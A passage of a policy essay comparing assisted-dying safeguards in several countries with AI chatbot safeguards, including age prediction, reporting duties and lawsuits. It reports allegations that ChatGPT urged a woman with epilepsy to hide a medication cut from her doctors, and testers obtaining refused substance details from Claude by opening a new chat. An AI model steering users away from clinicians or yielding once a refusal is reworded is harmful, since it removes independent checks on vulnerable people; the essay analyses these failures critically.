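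Defenders of the two systems reply that most of the missing cases are misclassified and few are concealed. Researchers decide from a doctor's answers whether a death counts as euthanasia, but the doctor may have thought of the same act as relieving pain in a patient's last days. The Flemish figures support this reply quite well. Doctors who considered their act euthanasia reported it 93% of the time, and unreported cases were much more common when the doctor thought the patient had less than a week to live.

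But the doctors who didn't report had also taken less care. They had consulted another doctor in 55% of unreported cases, compared with 98% of reported cases. There was no written request in 88% of unreported cases, compared with 18% of reported ones. A doctor who believes she is treating pain has no reason to arrange a second opinion. So an honest mistake about what to call the act can mean that no second doctor assesses the case and no one reviews it afterwards.

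Among the cases that doctors do report, the record looks very good. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Annual report 2022* lists 133 breaches in 91,565 Dutch cases over twenty years, or about one in 690, and one criminal prosecution. In *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, Wels and Hamarat (2025) analysed all 33,580 valid reported cases. They found that population ageing and growth explained about a quarter of the increase in cases, and that psychiatric and cognitive cases stayed stable. They conclude that the safeguards "appear effective".

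Stable totals can't show whether doctors handled individual cases properly, though, and neither study could include deaths that doctors never reported. The Dutch breach rate is probably low partly because doctors follow the rules and partly because the committees miss breaches. Doctors know that someone will read their files, and *How does regulation influence euthanasia practice in Belgium?*, an interview study of doctors and nurses, supports the view that clear legal boundaries and the threat of criminal trials influence what they do. Researchers could estimate how much the committees miss by giving them realistic invented files with known breaches, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

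### Why a second assessor may add little

A second opinion is most valuable when the two assessors make different mistakes. Suppose each assessor approves 10% of requests from people who don't qualify. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1% of those requests (10% of 10%).

Now suppose half of each assessor's misses have a shared cause, such as a depressed patient who is unusually good at appearing well. If *m* is the share of bad cases each assessor misses and *s* is the share that fools both for the same reason, the share both miss is

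*s* + (*m* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*)

The first term covers cases that would mislead any assessor, and the second covers the remaining cases that both assessors miss by chance. With *m* at 10% and *s* at 5%, the result is about 5.3%, more than five times what it would be if errors were independent. The table adds a third assessor and shows how many of 1,000 bad cases all the assessors miss.

| Number of assessors | Errors independent | Half of each one's misses share a cause |
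|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 53 |
| Three | 1 | 50 |

When assessors' errors share a cause, the third assessor catches only about three more cases. Adding more such assessors can't bring the number of missed cases below 50, because they all miss the same 50. Only an assessor with different training or information could catch those.

The percentages are invented, but the Dutch case of the woman with chronic depression had the same problem. Neither the doctor nor the consultant was a psychiatrist, so both could easily have missed the same thing. Agreement from a psychiatrist would have been much stronger evidence than agreement from a second general practitioner.

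Extra assessors also turn away more people who qualify. If two assessors each wrongly reject 10% of these people and either can block a request, together they reject 19% when their errors are independent, and about 15% when half of those errors share a cause. A second assessor who thinks exactly like the first adds no wrongful rejections, because they never change the outcome.

### A second model, a human reviewer or a handoff

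AI companies already use something like a second assessor when a classifier checks a conversation. If the company trained the classifier and the chatbot on similar data or the same guidelines, the two will probably share many mistakes. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models they tested handled indirect signs of risk poorly, so even a competitor's model may have similar weaknesses.

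A second model can still help. When Stamatis and colleagues used another AI model to check the Ash chatbot's conversations, clinicians confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 45 conversations that Ash's own classifier had not flagged, so the two systems didn't make all the same errors. The most important number here is how many cases both systems missed, but we don't know it because nobody read the conversations that neither system flagged.

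When two models read the same text, any errors in the text affect both. If someone in a suicidal crisis falsely claims to have pancreatic cancer, a differently trained model is no more able to check the claim than the first.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that some companies may pass a conversation to a human review team if the user seems to be in imminent danger. These reviewers have different training from a model and might recognise a tone it would miss, but they see only the transcript and can't ask the user anything. They should form a view before they see the model's, since the specialists in the Turkish guardianship study changed their minds half as often when they could see a model's answer.

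Handing the user off to a person can solve the problem of shared information, because that person can ask new questions and perhaps visit the user or check medical records. But in the research on warm handoffs that Saltz and Leibowicz cite, a human provider made the introduction, and it isn't clear how much of the benefit would remain if a chatbot made it.

The closest existing role may be the "gatekeeper" in suicide prevention. Gatekeepers are members of the public who learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it, a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer). One expert whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots could do the same. The role suits a chatbot fairly well because gatekeepers don't diagnose anyone or decide who qualifies for anything.

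A handoff can also frighten people away. Some avoid helplines because they fear the police will come or a hospital will hold them against their will. A chatbot should therefore explain who will answer and what they might do, and ask the user's permission before the handoff unless the danger is immediate.

For the woman in Portland, the second opinion that matters is her hospice nurse's or doctor's. The chatbot could help her write a message asking to talk about Oregon's law. The nurse should still ask her to explain in her own words what she wants and why, because a summary from the chatbot would repeat anything it had misunderstood. The Dutch rule about seeing the patient alone guards against a similar problem.

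### A lawsuit about hiding a plan from doctors

A model can also weaken the checks that other people provide. Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after reducing her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT weakened these checks in her case, and they sued OpenAI in a California state court in October 2026. The suit accuses ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

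The family's suit alleges that ChatGPT advised Wan to keep her plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed how much medication she was taking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* notes that no court has tested these allegations. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. When she said she distrusted her doctors, the chatbot suggested that their advice came from risk aversion.

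In the logs, ChatGPT occasionally told Wan to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it didn't, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models recognise urgent situations better. Critics had called the older model, GPT-4o, too agreeable, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT the day after Wan died.

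If the allegations are true, the advice to hide the plan created a separate danger from the advice to reduce the medication, because a doctor who knew about the plan could have objected to it. The blood test would have been an even better check because its result didn't depend on what Wan or the chatbot believed. In the earlier example, a second assessor with independent errors reduces missed cases from 10% to 1%. If the first assessor persuades the patient not to see the second, the figure stays at 10%.

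Wan wasn't seeking an assisted death, but the same thing could happen to someone who is. A man preparing for his assessment might ask a chatbot how to answer questions about his mood. The chatbot could reasonably explain why doctors ask and help him describe his feelings accurately. It shouldn't help him hide his depression, because the assessment would then fail without the assessor knowing.

Wan's family argues that OpenAI could have prevented her death by making medical advice off-limits. A ban that broad would also deprive the woman in Portland of an explanation of symptom control. A narrower rule would forbid models from helping users hide relevant facts from clinicians who are treating or assessing them. A model could still help a patient change doctors, which she has good reason to do if hers dismisses her pain.

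### Who reviews chatbot failures

Companies review most failures themselves. They have the transcripts, know which version of the model was running and can fix it quickly. But they are about as independent as the Belgian commission member who kept silent about his own case, because they also decide what counts as a failure and how much to publish.

Courts are more independent, and they can compel a company to hand over evidence it would prefer to keep private. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In a similar case against Character.AI, a judge had allowed most of a family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output.

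But courts are slow and hear only the cases people bring, most of which will involve too little caution. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raine family wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically whenever a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. The bereaved parents' demand is understandable, but ending the conversation could leave someone alone in a crisis. A dying patient who got a helpline number instead of an answer is unlikely to sue, so judges will rarely hear about the harm caused by too much caution.

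California's SB 243, which Saltz and Leibowicz mention as emerging regulation, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users with suicidal thoughts. Under the law as passed in 2025, from July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure alone doesn't reveal failures, because a high number could mean that a chatbot recognises many people in danger or that it gives the helpline to everyone who mentions death.

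The EU's AI Act goes further by obliging developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. But the developer first has to conclude that its system contributed to the death. Flemish doctors had similar discretion, and many didn't recognise their own cases as reportable.

Some families want oversight before harm occurs. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, about a separate suit, quotes a demand that OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health until it has rigorous testing and independent oversight.

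### What a reporting duty would require

Under a duty modelled on the Dutch one, a company might, for example, have to report whenever it learns that a user died by suicide or survived a serious attempt within, say, 30 days of a conversation with its chatbot about wanting to die. The company would have to report even if it thought the chatbot had behaved perfectly, just as a Dutch doctor must report a death that met every criterion.

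A Dutch doctor is usually present at an assisted death, but a chatbot company often won't know that a user has died and may only see that they have stopped logging in. Coroners and families would therefore need a way to submit cases directly. The review process would also need privacy rules, since a transcript can contain things the dead person never wanted relatives to read.

The file should contain the full conversation, the model version, the system prompt, any stored memories or safety summaries, and a record of what the classifiers flagged and which banners appeared. Without the classifier records, reviewers couldn't tell whether the system failed to detect the danger or detected it and responded badly.

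The reviewers should include suicide prevention specialists, palliative care clinicians and people who understand how the models work, and nobody should review a product they helped to build. They would need the power to question the company, a deadline, and a duty to publish anonymised findings so that other companies could prevent the same failure in their own models.

Reviewing every conversation would be impossible. By the earlier estimate, about 1.2 million people a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Assessing one conversation from each of these users would take more than 300,000 reviewers, working at the Dutch committees' pace with three people on each file. So the duty would have to cover serious incidents and a random sample of ordinary conversations about dying.

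The random sample would also correct a bias in the incident reports, which cover only suicides and suicide attempts. It would include patients who asked a lawful question and were given only a phone number. If regulators counted only deaths and attempts, companies would have a strong reason to make their models more cautious and little reason to find out which patients went without help as a result.

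## Excluding minors

The best-known lawsuits over chatbots and suicide concern teenagers, including Adam Raine. Most assisted-dying laws exclude minors. Canada, the Australian states and the US states that allow assisted dying all require the person to be at least 18, regardless of how ill they are or how well they understand the decision. Belgium and the Netherlands accept some minors who are mature enough to decide.

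### A fixed age or a test of maturity

Belgium removed its age limit in 2014. A minor there must have the "capacity for discernment", roughly the four abilities that clinicians look for in adults, and a child psychiatrist or psychologist must confirm this in writing. The other conditions are stricter than for adults. The suffering must be physical, the doctor must expect death soon, and the parents must agree. The first three minors, who died in 2016 and 2017, were 9, 11 and 17. By the end of 2023, minors accounted for fewer than ten of the more than 33,000 Belgian cases that Wels and Hamarat analysed.

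Dutch law allows assisted dying at a patient's request from the age of 12. Parents must agree if the patient is 12 to 15. If the patient is 16 or 17, the doctor must involve the parents in the decision, but they have no veto. The review committees usually receive zero to three reports about minors a year.

In February 2024 the Netherlands added a rule for terminally ill children aged 1 to 11 whose suffering palliative care cannot relieve. The government expected it to apply to five to ten children a year. These children are too young to make a valid legal request, so the doctor and parents decide. The doctor must still talk to the child as far as possible and can't go ahead if the child seems to object. The rule doesn't test the child's maturity, and because the patient doesn't make the request, this isn't really assisted dying in the usual sense.

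Supporters of a maturity test point out that a 17-year-old can have the same cancer and pain as an 18-year-old and understand them equally well. Many countries also let mature minors refuse treatment that would keep them alive. In 2023 a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended allowing assisted dying for mature minors whose death is reasonably foreseeable, but the law still excludes them.

Defenders of a fixed age reply that adolescents' judgement is still developing and that a sick child may be especially anxious to please their parents or spare them. Assessors already disagree about adults, and almost none of them have assessed a minor for assisted dying. A fixed age avoids such disagreements because it depends only on the patient's date of birth.

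Supporters can read the low case numbers as a sign of restraint, and opponents can read them as a sign that hardly anyone needs the rule. There are also far too few cases to show how well the maturity test works. If reviewers found no mistakes in eight cases, for example, the true error rate could still be as high as 31%.

A fixed age limit is the simplest legal safeguard, and it works well in a clinic because age is easy to check there. The patient's date of birth is on an identity document and throughout the medical record, and at least one clinician has usually met the patient. A chatbot usually has only the user's own claim about their age, which makes this safeguard one of the harder ones to copy.

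### How chatbots estimate age

ChatGPT asks for the user's age at sign-up and then tries to check it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses signals such as the account's age, the hours of use and the user's stated age to estimate whether the account belongs to a minor. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for under-18s. Adults can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI called such checks a "privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

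OpenAI concedes that its predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rate. According to a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. This is the only public figure, and with about 100 million underage users a week, it would mean 12 million minors misclassified. The figure is second-hand, and the system may have improved since, because the figure dates from early 2026 or before.

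ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, without saying how many. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so if the system misplaced only 2% of adults (an invented figure), about 18 million would be affected, and some of them would be dying. A patient who opened an account last week and uses it mostly at three in the morning gives the model little history and odd hours to go on, and she may be too ill to verify her age with a selfie.

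For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the system from outside by registering some test accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then writing as younger teenagers. According to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

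The test may explain part of this result. Adults did the typing, presumably during working hours, so some behavioural signals could have pointed to an adult. That can't excuse the failure to act on a plain statement of age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises automatic placement for anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, although OpenAI may have meant only the age given at sign-up.

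Anthropic has a simpler rule that nobody under 18 may use Claude.ai. Users report their own age. In its December 2025 post, the company wrote that a classifier flags users who say in conversation that they are minors, and that the company disables their accounts once a review confirms this. It was also working on detecting subtler signs that a user is a minor.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (March 2026) found gaps in the enforcement of this rule. Its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17. Claude often asked their age before discussing mental health, and if they dodged the question, it assumed they were teenagers and adjusted its replies. But it asked inconsistently in response to similar prompts. It also no longer suspected a user was a minor once they started a new chat, and users could edit or delete the age stored in their profile. Claude didn't remove testers or stop engaging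 even when there was strong evidence that they were minors. A slow review might have caught some of them later, and Anthropic has replaced the models tested (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), so Claude may perform better now.

The more serious finding was that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat could open another and get details about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. Better age checks would not protect suicidal adults from this.

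### Rules for users under 18

Identifying a minor helps only if the minor then gets a better reply. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: put their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and be transparent. It says the model should take extra care with topics such as suicide, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret, but it does not list terminal illness.

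Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT's replies before and after the teen version launched in August 2026. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. Fowler reports that on those prompts, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share referring the user to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. After the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. OpenAI could have changed the model between rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes.

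For a dying teenager, the shift towards trusted adults might be an improvement, because his nurse has met him, unlike a hotline counsellor. But the prompts were about mental health crises, where falling referrals are worrying.

OpenAI also notifies parents who have linked their accounts if it detects signs of acute distress. Using more than a dozen new accounts, Common Sense Media's testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours first, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long. A system this unreliable could also send false alerts, such as telling the parents of a child with terminal cancer that he may be discussing suicide when he had asked whether he would be in pain.

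### California's law and the lawsuits

When the operator of a companion chatbot knows that a user is a minor, California's SB 243 requires it to tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit content. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, it has some reason not to find out users' ages. The law also requires a protocol for suicidal users, who face the greatest danger, and this duty applies whatever the user's age.

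Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT's "conversational warmth" encouraged their son to take his own life, according to *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025). Three weeks after they sued, OpenAI announced its age-prediction system and promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing among other things that its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

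Assisted-dying laws make clinicians responsible for checking a patient's age, whereas the argument about consent relies on terms of service that make the child responsible. A doctor in Oregon who prescribed lethal drugs to a 16-year-old could not defend herself by saying that the boy was too young to request them.

Eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends. OpenAI responded that it already has protections for children and will keep improving them. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT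 and impose penalties (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*).

If Arizona's allegation is true, it matters a great deal for seriously ill teenagers, who may already be hiding their fears to protect their parents.

### A 16-year-old who asks what dying will be like

A 16-year-old boy has bone cancer that has spread, and his doctors have told him they can't cure it. He asks an AI, "I'm 16 and I have terminal cancer. What is dying going to be like?"

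A boy who is dying of cancer and asks what to expect is too young for an assisted death in Oregon or Canada. The age limit protects him from making an irreversible decision too young, but he isn't making one by asking, so the limit doesn't settle whether he should get an honest answer. He will die of the cancer whether or not anyone tells him what to expect, and refusing to answer leaves him to imagine it or search for it alone.

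The best-known evidence comes from *Talking about Death with Children Who Have Severe Malignant Disease* (Kreicbergs, Valdimarsdóttir and colleagues, 2004), which surveyed Swedish parents who had lost a child to cancer four to nine years earlier. Of the 429 who answered the question, 147 had talked with their child about death, and none of them regretted it. Among those who hadn't, 69 of 258 (27%) regretted not doing so. Regret was more common among those parents who had sensed that their child knew death was near (47%) than among the others (13%).

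None of the 147 parents who talked with their child regretted it, which makes a true rate of regret above about 2% unlikely. But the parents weren't assigned to talk or stay silent. Those who talked may have had children who wanted to, and most of those who stayed silent had no regrets either. The researchers also couldn't ask the children. The study therefore suggests that parents rarely regret an honest conversation, but it doesn't show that every child should have one, and it didn't examine conversations with software.

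Guidance for clinicians supports this. *End of life care for infants, children and young people with life-limiting conditions* (2016), by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises them to be honest and realistic, to take account of the child's age and understanding, and to ask how the child wants to be involved in decisions. A model can follow most of this advice. It could first ask whether he wants the general picture or has a particular worry. It could then explain that people usually sleep more and eat less towards the end, that their breathing often changes, and that his team has ways to treat pain and breathlessness. It should admit that it can't predict how things will go for him.

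The model could also offer to help him work out how to raise this with his parents or his nurse. That would fit OpenAI's commitment to offline support, and it is where the Swedish findings are most useful. If he wrote that he couldn't wait for the cancer and wanted to die now, the model should ask directly about suicide and urge him to wake someone. If he uploaded a scan report that nobody had discussed with him, the model would do better to help him prepare questions for his oncologist than to work out his prognosis.

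Anthropic's age rule makes this harder, because by stating his age the boy has told Claude that he isn't allowed to use it. Common Sense Media thinks the most responsible response to an apparent teenager is to refuse to engage or end the chat. That is reasonable for a product built for adults, but ending the chat right after this question would be cruel. Anthropic could let Claude answer him briefly and suggest calling his hospital team's night line before the company closes his account.

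### When the user's age is uncertain

If he had left out his age, a company could have treated him as an adult, treated him as a minor, or decided based on the risk of the content. The table compares these approaches to users of uncertain age across four requests. The entries are inferences, since no company has published a policy on these requests.

| Request | Treat as adult | Treat as minor | Go by the risk of the content |
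|---|---|---|---|
| What dying is usually like | Full answer | Perhaps only a referral | Honest, gentle answer for everyone |
| How an assisted-dying law works | Full answer | Perhaps no answer | Same facts for everyone, including the minimum age |
| Help with farewell letters | Given | Withheld | Given with good evidence of the person's situation |
| Methods of dying | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

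Treating uncertain users as adults suits the woman in Portland but exposes every minor the system misses. Treating them as minors, as OpenAI does, is safer for those minors, and how much it harms adults depends on how good the under-18 reply is. An adult mistaken for a minor loses very little if teenagers get an honest answer about dying, but gets only a hotline number if that is all teenagers get.

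If an AI bases its reply on the content of the request, mistakes about the user's age matter less, because age changes the reply only for the farewell letters. Even for those, the user's situation matters more than their age. The boy's hospital can confirm his diagnosis, and a psychologist or nurse there could help him write to his younger sister.

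## Rules on who may raise assisted dying, and how

The boy with bone cancer, the woman in Portland and the man with motor neurone disease all brought up death themselves. It is less clear whether a model should ever mention assisted dying to someone who hasn't asked about it. Legislators have answered the same question about doctors in different ways.

The strictest rules reflect a fear that a suggestion from someone with authority can sound like a recommendation. Suppose a doctor includes assisted dying when she lists the options for a frail man who already worries about what his care costs his family. He may conclude that she thinks his life is no longer worth the trouble. She can't easily take the suggestion back, and he may not want to disappoint her because he depends on her for the rest of his care.

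But a doctor's silence also influences patients, because they rely on doctors to tell them what is available. A patient who has never heard of the law can't ask about it.

### Bans and duties

Victoria's 2017 law barred health practitioners from starting a discussion of assisted dying with a patient in their care. They could give information only if the patient asked. Critics called this the "gag clause". New Zealand's law, in force since 2021, has a similar ban.

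Researchers have found some evidence that Victoria's ban kept patients from learning about the law. Willmott, White and colleagues interviewed 32 doctors in the state's scheme and reported in 2021 that the doctors saw the ban as one of the main barriers for patients. Families who had helped someone apply made the same complaint in later interviews. Victoria's five-year review found that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and some migrant communities had trouble getting timely information, according to Dying With Dignity Victoria's *Case For Reform*, a campaign document.

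But everyone in those interviews had found out about the law. The patients most relevant to the ban's effect died without hearing of it, and nobody seems to have counted them. By June 2025, 1,683 people had died under the Victorian law, roughly 0.6% of all deaths in the state over those six years. The low share fits the claim that the ban kept people away, but Victoria also required a permit for each case and made most patients take the substance themselves, so we can't tell how much the ban contributed. A survey asking randomly chosen bereaved families whether the patient had known of the option would give a better estimate.

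Victoria has since adopted new rules, which Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues (2025) describe in *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025*, a briefing by the state's parliamentary library. A doctor or nurse practitioner may raise assisted dying, but only while discussing end-of-life care, and must take reasonable steps to make sure the patient also knows about treatment, palliative care and their likely outcomes. Other health workers may raise it too, but must tell the patient that a doctor is the better person to discuss it with. Breaking these rules counts as unprofessional conduct. The general practitioners' college called the change a "sensible step" (Burge (2025), in *Major step to remove GP 'gag clause'*), while some medical ethicists and religious leaders had concerns about the bill as a whole.

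Parliament passed the reform on 18 November 2025, and the Premier of Victoria (2025) promised it would take effect within 18 months. The bill required it to start by 19 April 2027. The old rule seems to have still applied in early November 2026, when *VAD telehealth reform an 'issue of equity'* (Talakovski, 2026) listed Victoria and South Australia as places where doctors may give information only on request. In Western Australia, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), doctors can already raise the subject if they also discuss treatment and palliative care. Queensland and New South Wales have similar rules.

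Canada goes furthest in encouraging clinicians to tell patients about assisted dying. Counselling someone to die by suicide is still a crime there, but giving information about lawful assisted dying is not. The national association of clinicians who assess and provide assisted dying advises its members that they have a professional duty to raise it with patients who may qualify. But under Health Canada's 2023 model practice standard, clinicians should first find out whether assisted dying would be consistent with the patient's values and goals, and mention it only if so.

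The Australian condition concerns what else the doctor mentions, while the Canadian standard concerns what the doctor already knows about the patient. A model could easily meet the Australian condition every time by adding a paragraph on palliative care. It would often fail the Canadian standard, because it may have received only three messages from the user.

### Unprompted offers to Canadian veterans

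In August 2022, Global News reported that a Veterans Affairs Canada employee had suggested assisted dying to a veteran who was seeking help with post-traumatic stress and a brain injury and had not asked about it. The department apologised and began an investigation, and that November the minister referred the matter to the federal police.

The department reported in March 2023 that it had confirmed four cases. It attributed all four to one employee, who no longer worked there, and found no sign of a wider problem. Recommending assisted dying was not part of its staff's job, and it told them to send veterans who asked about it to their own doctors. Christine Gauthier, a retired corporal and former Paralympian, had told a parliamentary committee that the department offered her an assisted death while she was trying to get a wheelchair lift. The department did not confirm her account.

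Critics of Canada's law say these cases show what happens when officials see death as one more service. The official findings support a narrower conclusion, that one person did something serious that the rules already forbade. But the department was investigating itself, partly from its own files, and employees may not write down improper suggestions they make by phone.

The veterans had good reason to find the offer frightening. It came from someone with no medical role, at an agency that controlled their support and would spend less if they died. An insurer or benefits office that puts a chatbot on its website has the same conflict of interest. One employee raised assisted dying with four veterans, but a badly written system prompt could make a chatbot raise it with every claimant who mentions being ill. A model deployed there should never bring up assisted dying, and its developer should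 make that a rule the insurer or office can't change. If a user asks about it, the model can refer them to their doctor and an official source.

### Carr v Attorney-General

A rule can also restrict conversations that lawmakers never meant to stop, or at least never expected to be lawful. In 2005 the Australian parliament made it a crime to use a "carriage service", which includes phones, email and the internet, to encourage suicide. The law was aimed at websites that pushed vulnerable people towards suicide and at online instructions that got round a ban on importing suicide kits. Victoria legalised assisted dying in 2017.

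Nicholas Carr, a Melbourne doctor authorised to assess patients under the Victorian law, wanted to know whether he could consult them by phone or video. He asked the Federal Court of Australia to declare that a death under the state law was not "suicide" for the purposes of the federal offence. The judgment, *Carr v Attorney-General (Cth)* (2023), sets out the law and both sides' arguments.

A person commits the offence if they use a carriage service to access, send or publish material that directly or indirectly counsels or incites suicide, or that promotes or teaches a particular method. They must also intend the material to be used in that way. Public debate about euthanasia is exempt unless the speaker has that intention. The maximum fine for each offence is now about A$364,000, according to the National Secular Lobby's *Why can't a doctor discuss assisted dying over the phone?* (2026),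 which supports changing the law.

Carr had three main arguments. The first was that the offence existed to protect vulnerable people from pressure, and Victoria's parliament had decided that a lawful assisted death was not a harm of that kind. The second was that courts usually read old statutes in the light of current meanings, and Australians had come to see assisted dying as different from suicide. The third was that, under a clause in the federal code, this part of the code was not intended to limit state laws.

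Justice Wendy Abraham rejected all three. The code did not define "suicide", so the word had its ordinary meaning, the intentional taking of one's own life. No assisted-dying law was in force anywhere in Australia in 2005, so parliament could hardly have meant to exempt one. Abraham also pointed to a report from that year in which a Senate committee accepted that the offence could cover a doctor's communications with a patient. The clause about state laws could prevent a federal statute from displacing state law across a whole field, but it couldn't save a state law that directly conflicted with a federal one, because the Australian constitution gives priority to the federal law.

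Parliament knew in 2005 that the offence could cover doctors. Helping a patient to die was then a crime everywhere in the country, and Parliament did not foresee that the states would make some of that help lawful. The National Secular Lobby is therefore only partly right to call the result a "drafting accident".

The ruling forbids less than people often claim. Abraham's conclusion, as MercatorNet's *Australian court rules ‘voluntary assisted dying’ is suicide* quotes it, concerned doctors who provide "information about particular methods of committing suicide". Talakovski overstates this by writing that discussing assisted dying by telehealth is illegal. In 2005 the Attorney-General's Department had explained that "counsels" was meant to cover only urging someone to die by suicide or giving advice directed at the act itself. A phone call about who qualifies for assisted dying would probably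 fall outside that definition. But Victorian doctors must also tell patients about the substance and its effects during the formal assessments, and the judge noted that the same reasoning applied to those duties.

Doctors have reason to be more cautious than the law requires. The law firm Barry Nilsson advised keeping *all* information about assisted dying off phones and the internet "as a matter of caution" (*Court confirms that it's an offence to provide voluntary assisted dying services*). Carr predicted that the ruling would deter general practitioners from taking part at all (RACGP's *The law will be changed*). This mainly affects rural patients, who may have to travel long distances while dying or wait for a doctor to come to them.

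The ban still stood in November 2026. The governing Labor Party's conference had voted in July to support reform, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, personally opposed it, citing "the potential for misuse". In August the House of Representatives voted 74 to 12 to shut down debate on a reform bill, and a second bill has since stalled in the Senate. Go Gentle Australia's *'An issue of equity'* reports that on 27 October the health ministers of four states and the ACT asked the federal government to exclude deaths authorised by state law from the code's meaning of "suicide". Ferris (2023), writing for the parliamentary library, reports that even before the ruling the federal attorney-general had said the main obstacle was the difficulty of drafting an exemption to fit each state's law. Some academics had suggested guidelines against prosecuting doctors who follow state law, though they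 considered this second best.

### Could the ban reach a chatbot?

A chatbot's replies travel over the internet, so they are material on a carriage service. A prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the replies to encourage suicide or teach a method. A model isn't a person in law, but a company is, and Australian courts can attribute intention to a company that authorised or tacitly permitted an offence. Intention would be hard to prove if the company had trained its model to withhold methods, but easier if the company knew the model was providing them and left it running. No court appears to have considered the question.

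If the woman in Portland lived in Melbourne, a model could probably explain how to make a request with little risk of committing the offence, since the answer would neither describe a method nor urge her to do anything. Pressing her to apply would carry more risk. Describing how patients take the substance would too, but the policies considered earlier already rule that out for every user. A nervous legal department could still follow Barry Nilsson's advice and block the whole subject in Australia. Patients who can't get a doctor to discuss it by phone would then be unable to discuss it with a chatbot either.

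OpenAI's rules have a structure much like Australia's. A hospice that builds a chatbot can't override the root-level rule against enabling self-harm, just as Victoria can't override the federal code, and the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rule didn't address whether a lawful assisted death counts as self-harm. A general aim of staying helpful in benign situations won't settle a direct conflict either, for the same reason that the clause about state laws didn't help Carr. The ministers' proposed remedy, defining the term in the highest-ranking rule, would also work for OpenAI. One sentence stating that factual information about lawful assisted dying is not "enabling self-harm" would probably be enough, and OpenAI could add it much faster than parliament could change the law.

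Legislators could also easily write a rule on AI that is too broad. During the House of Lords debates on the first bill for England and Wales, Baroness Coffey proposed an amendment to keep AI out of assisted dying. The Bishop of Hereford shared some of her concern but called the amendment "too blunt an instrument", because doctors already use AI to read scans (Church of England parliamentary website, 2026). A total ban could deny a patient a better diagnosis, and the safeguards depend partly on diagnosis.

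### "Congratulations!"

The best-known complaint about AI and assisted dying comes from the Australian MP Andrew Hastie, who described an AI's response to a terminally ill constituent. None of these rules about who may start a conversation would have prevented the complaint, because the patient had raised the subject. Hastie's account is second-hand, and press reports conflict about what happened.

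The Queenslander reports that a chatbot's reply to the constituent included "Congratulations!" and "great to hear from you", and that he emailed Hastie about the reply in July. *Andrew Hastie Says Microsoft Copilot Suggested "congratulations!"* (Hunt, 2026) reports instead that the man wrote to Hastie about his plans, and that Microsoft's Copilot suggested those phrases as *Hastie's* reply.

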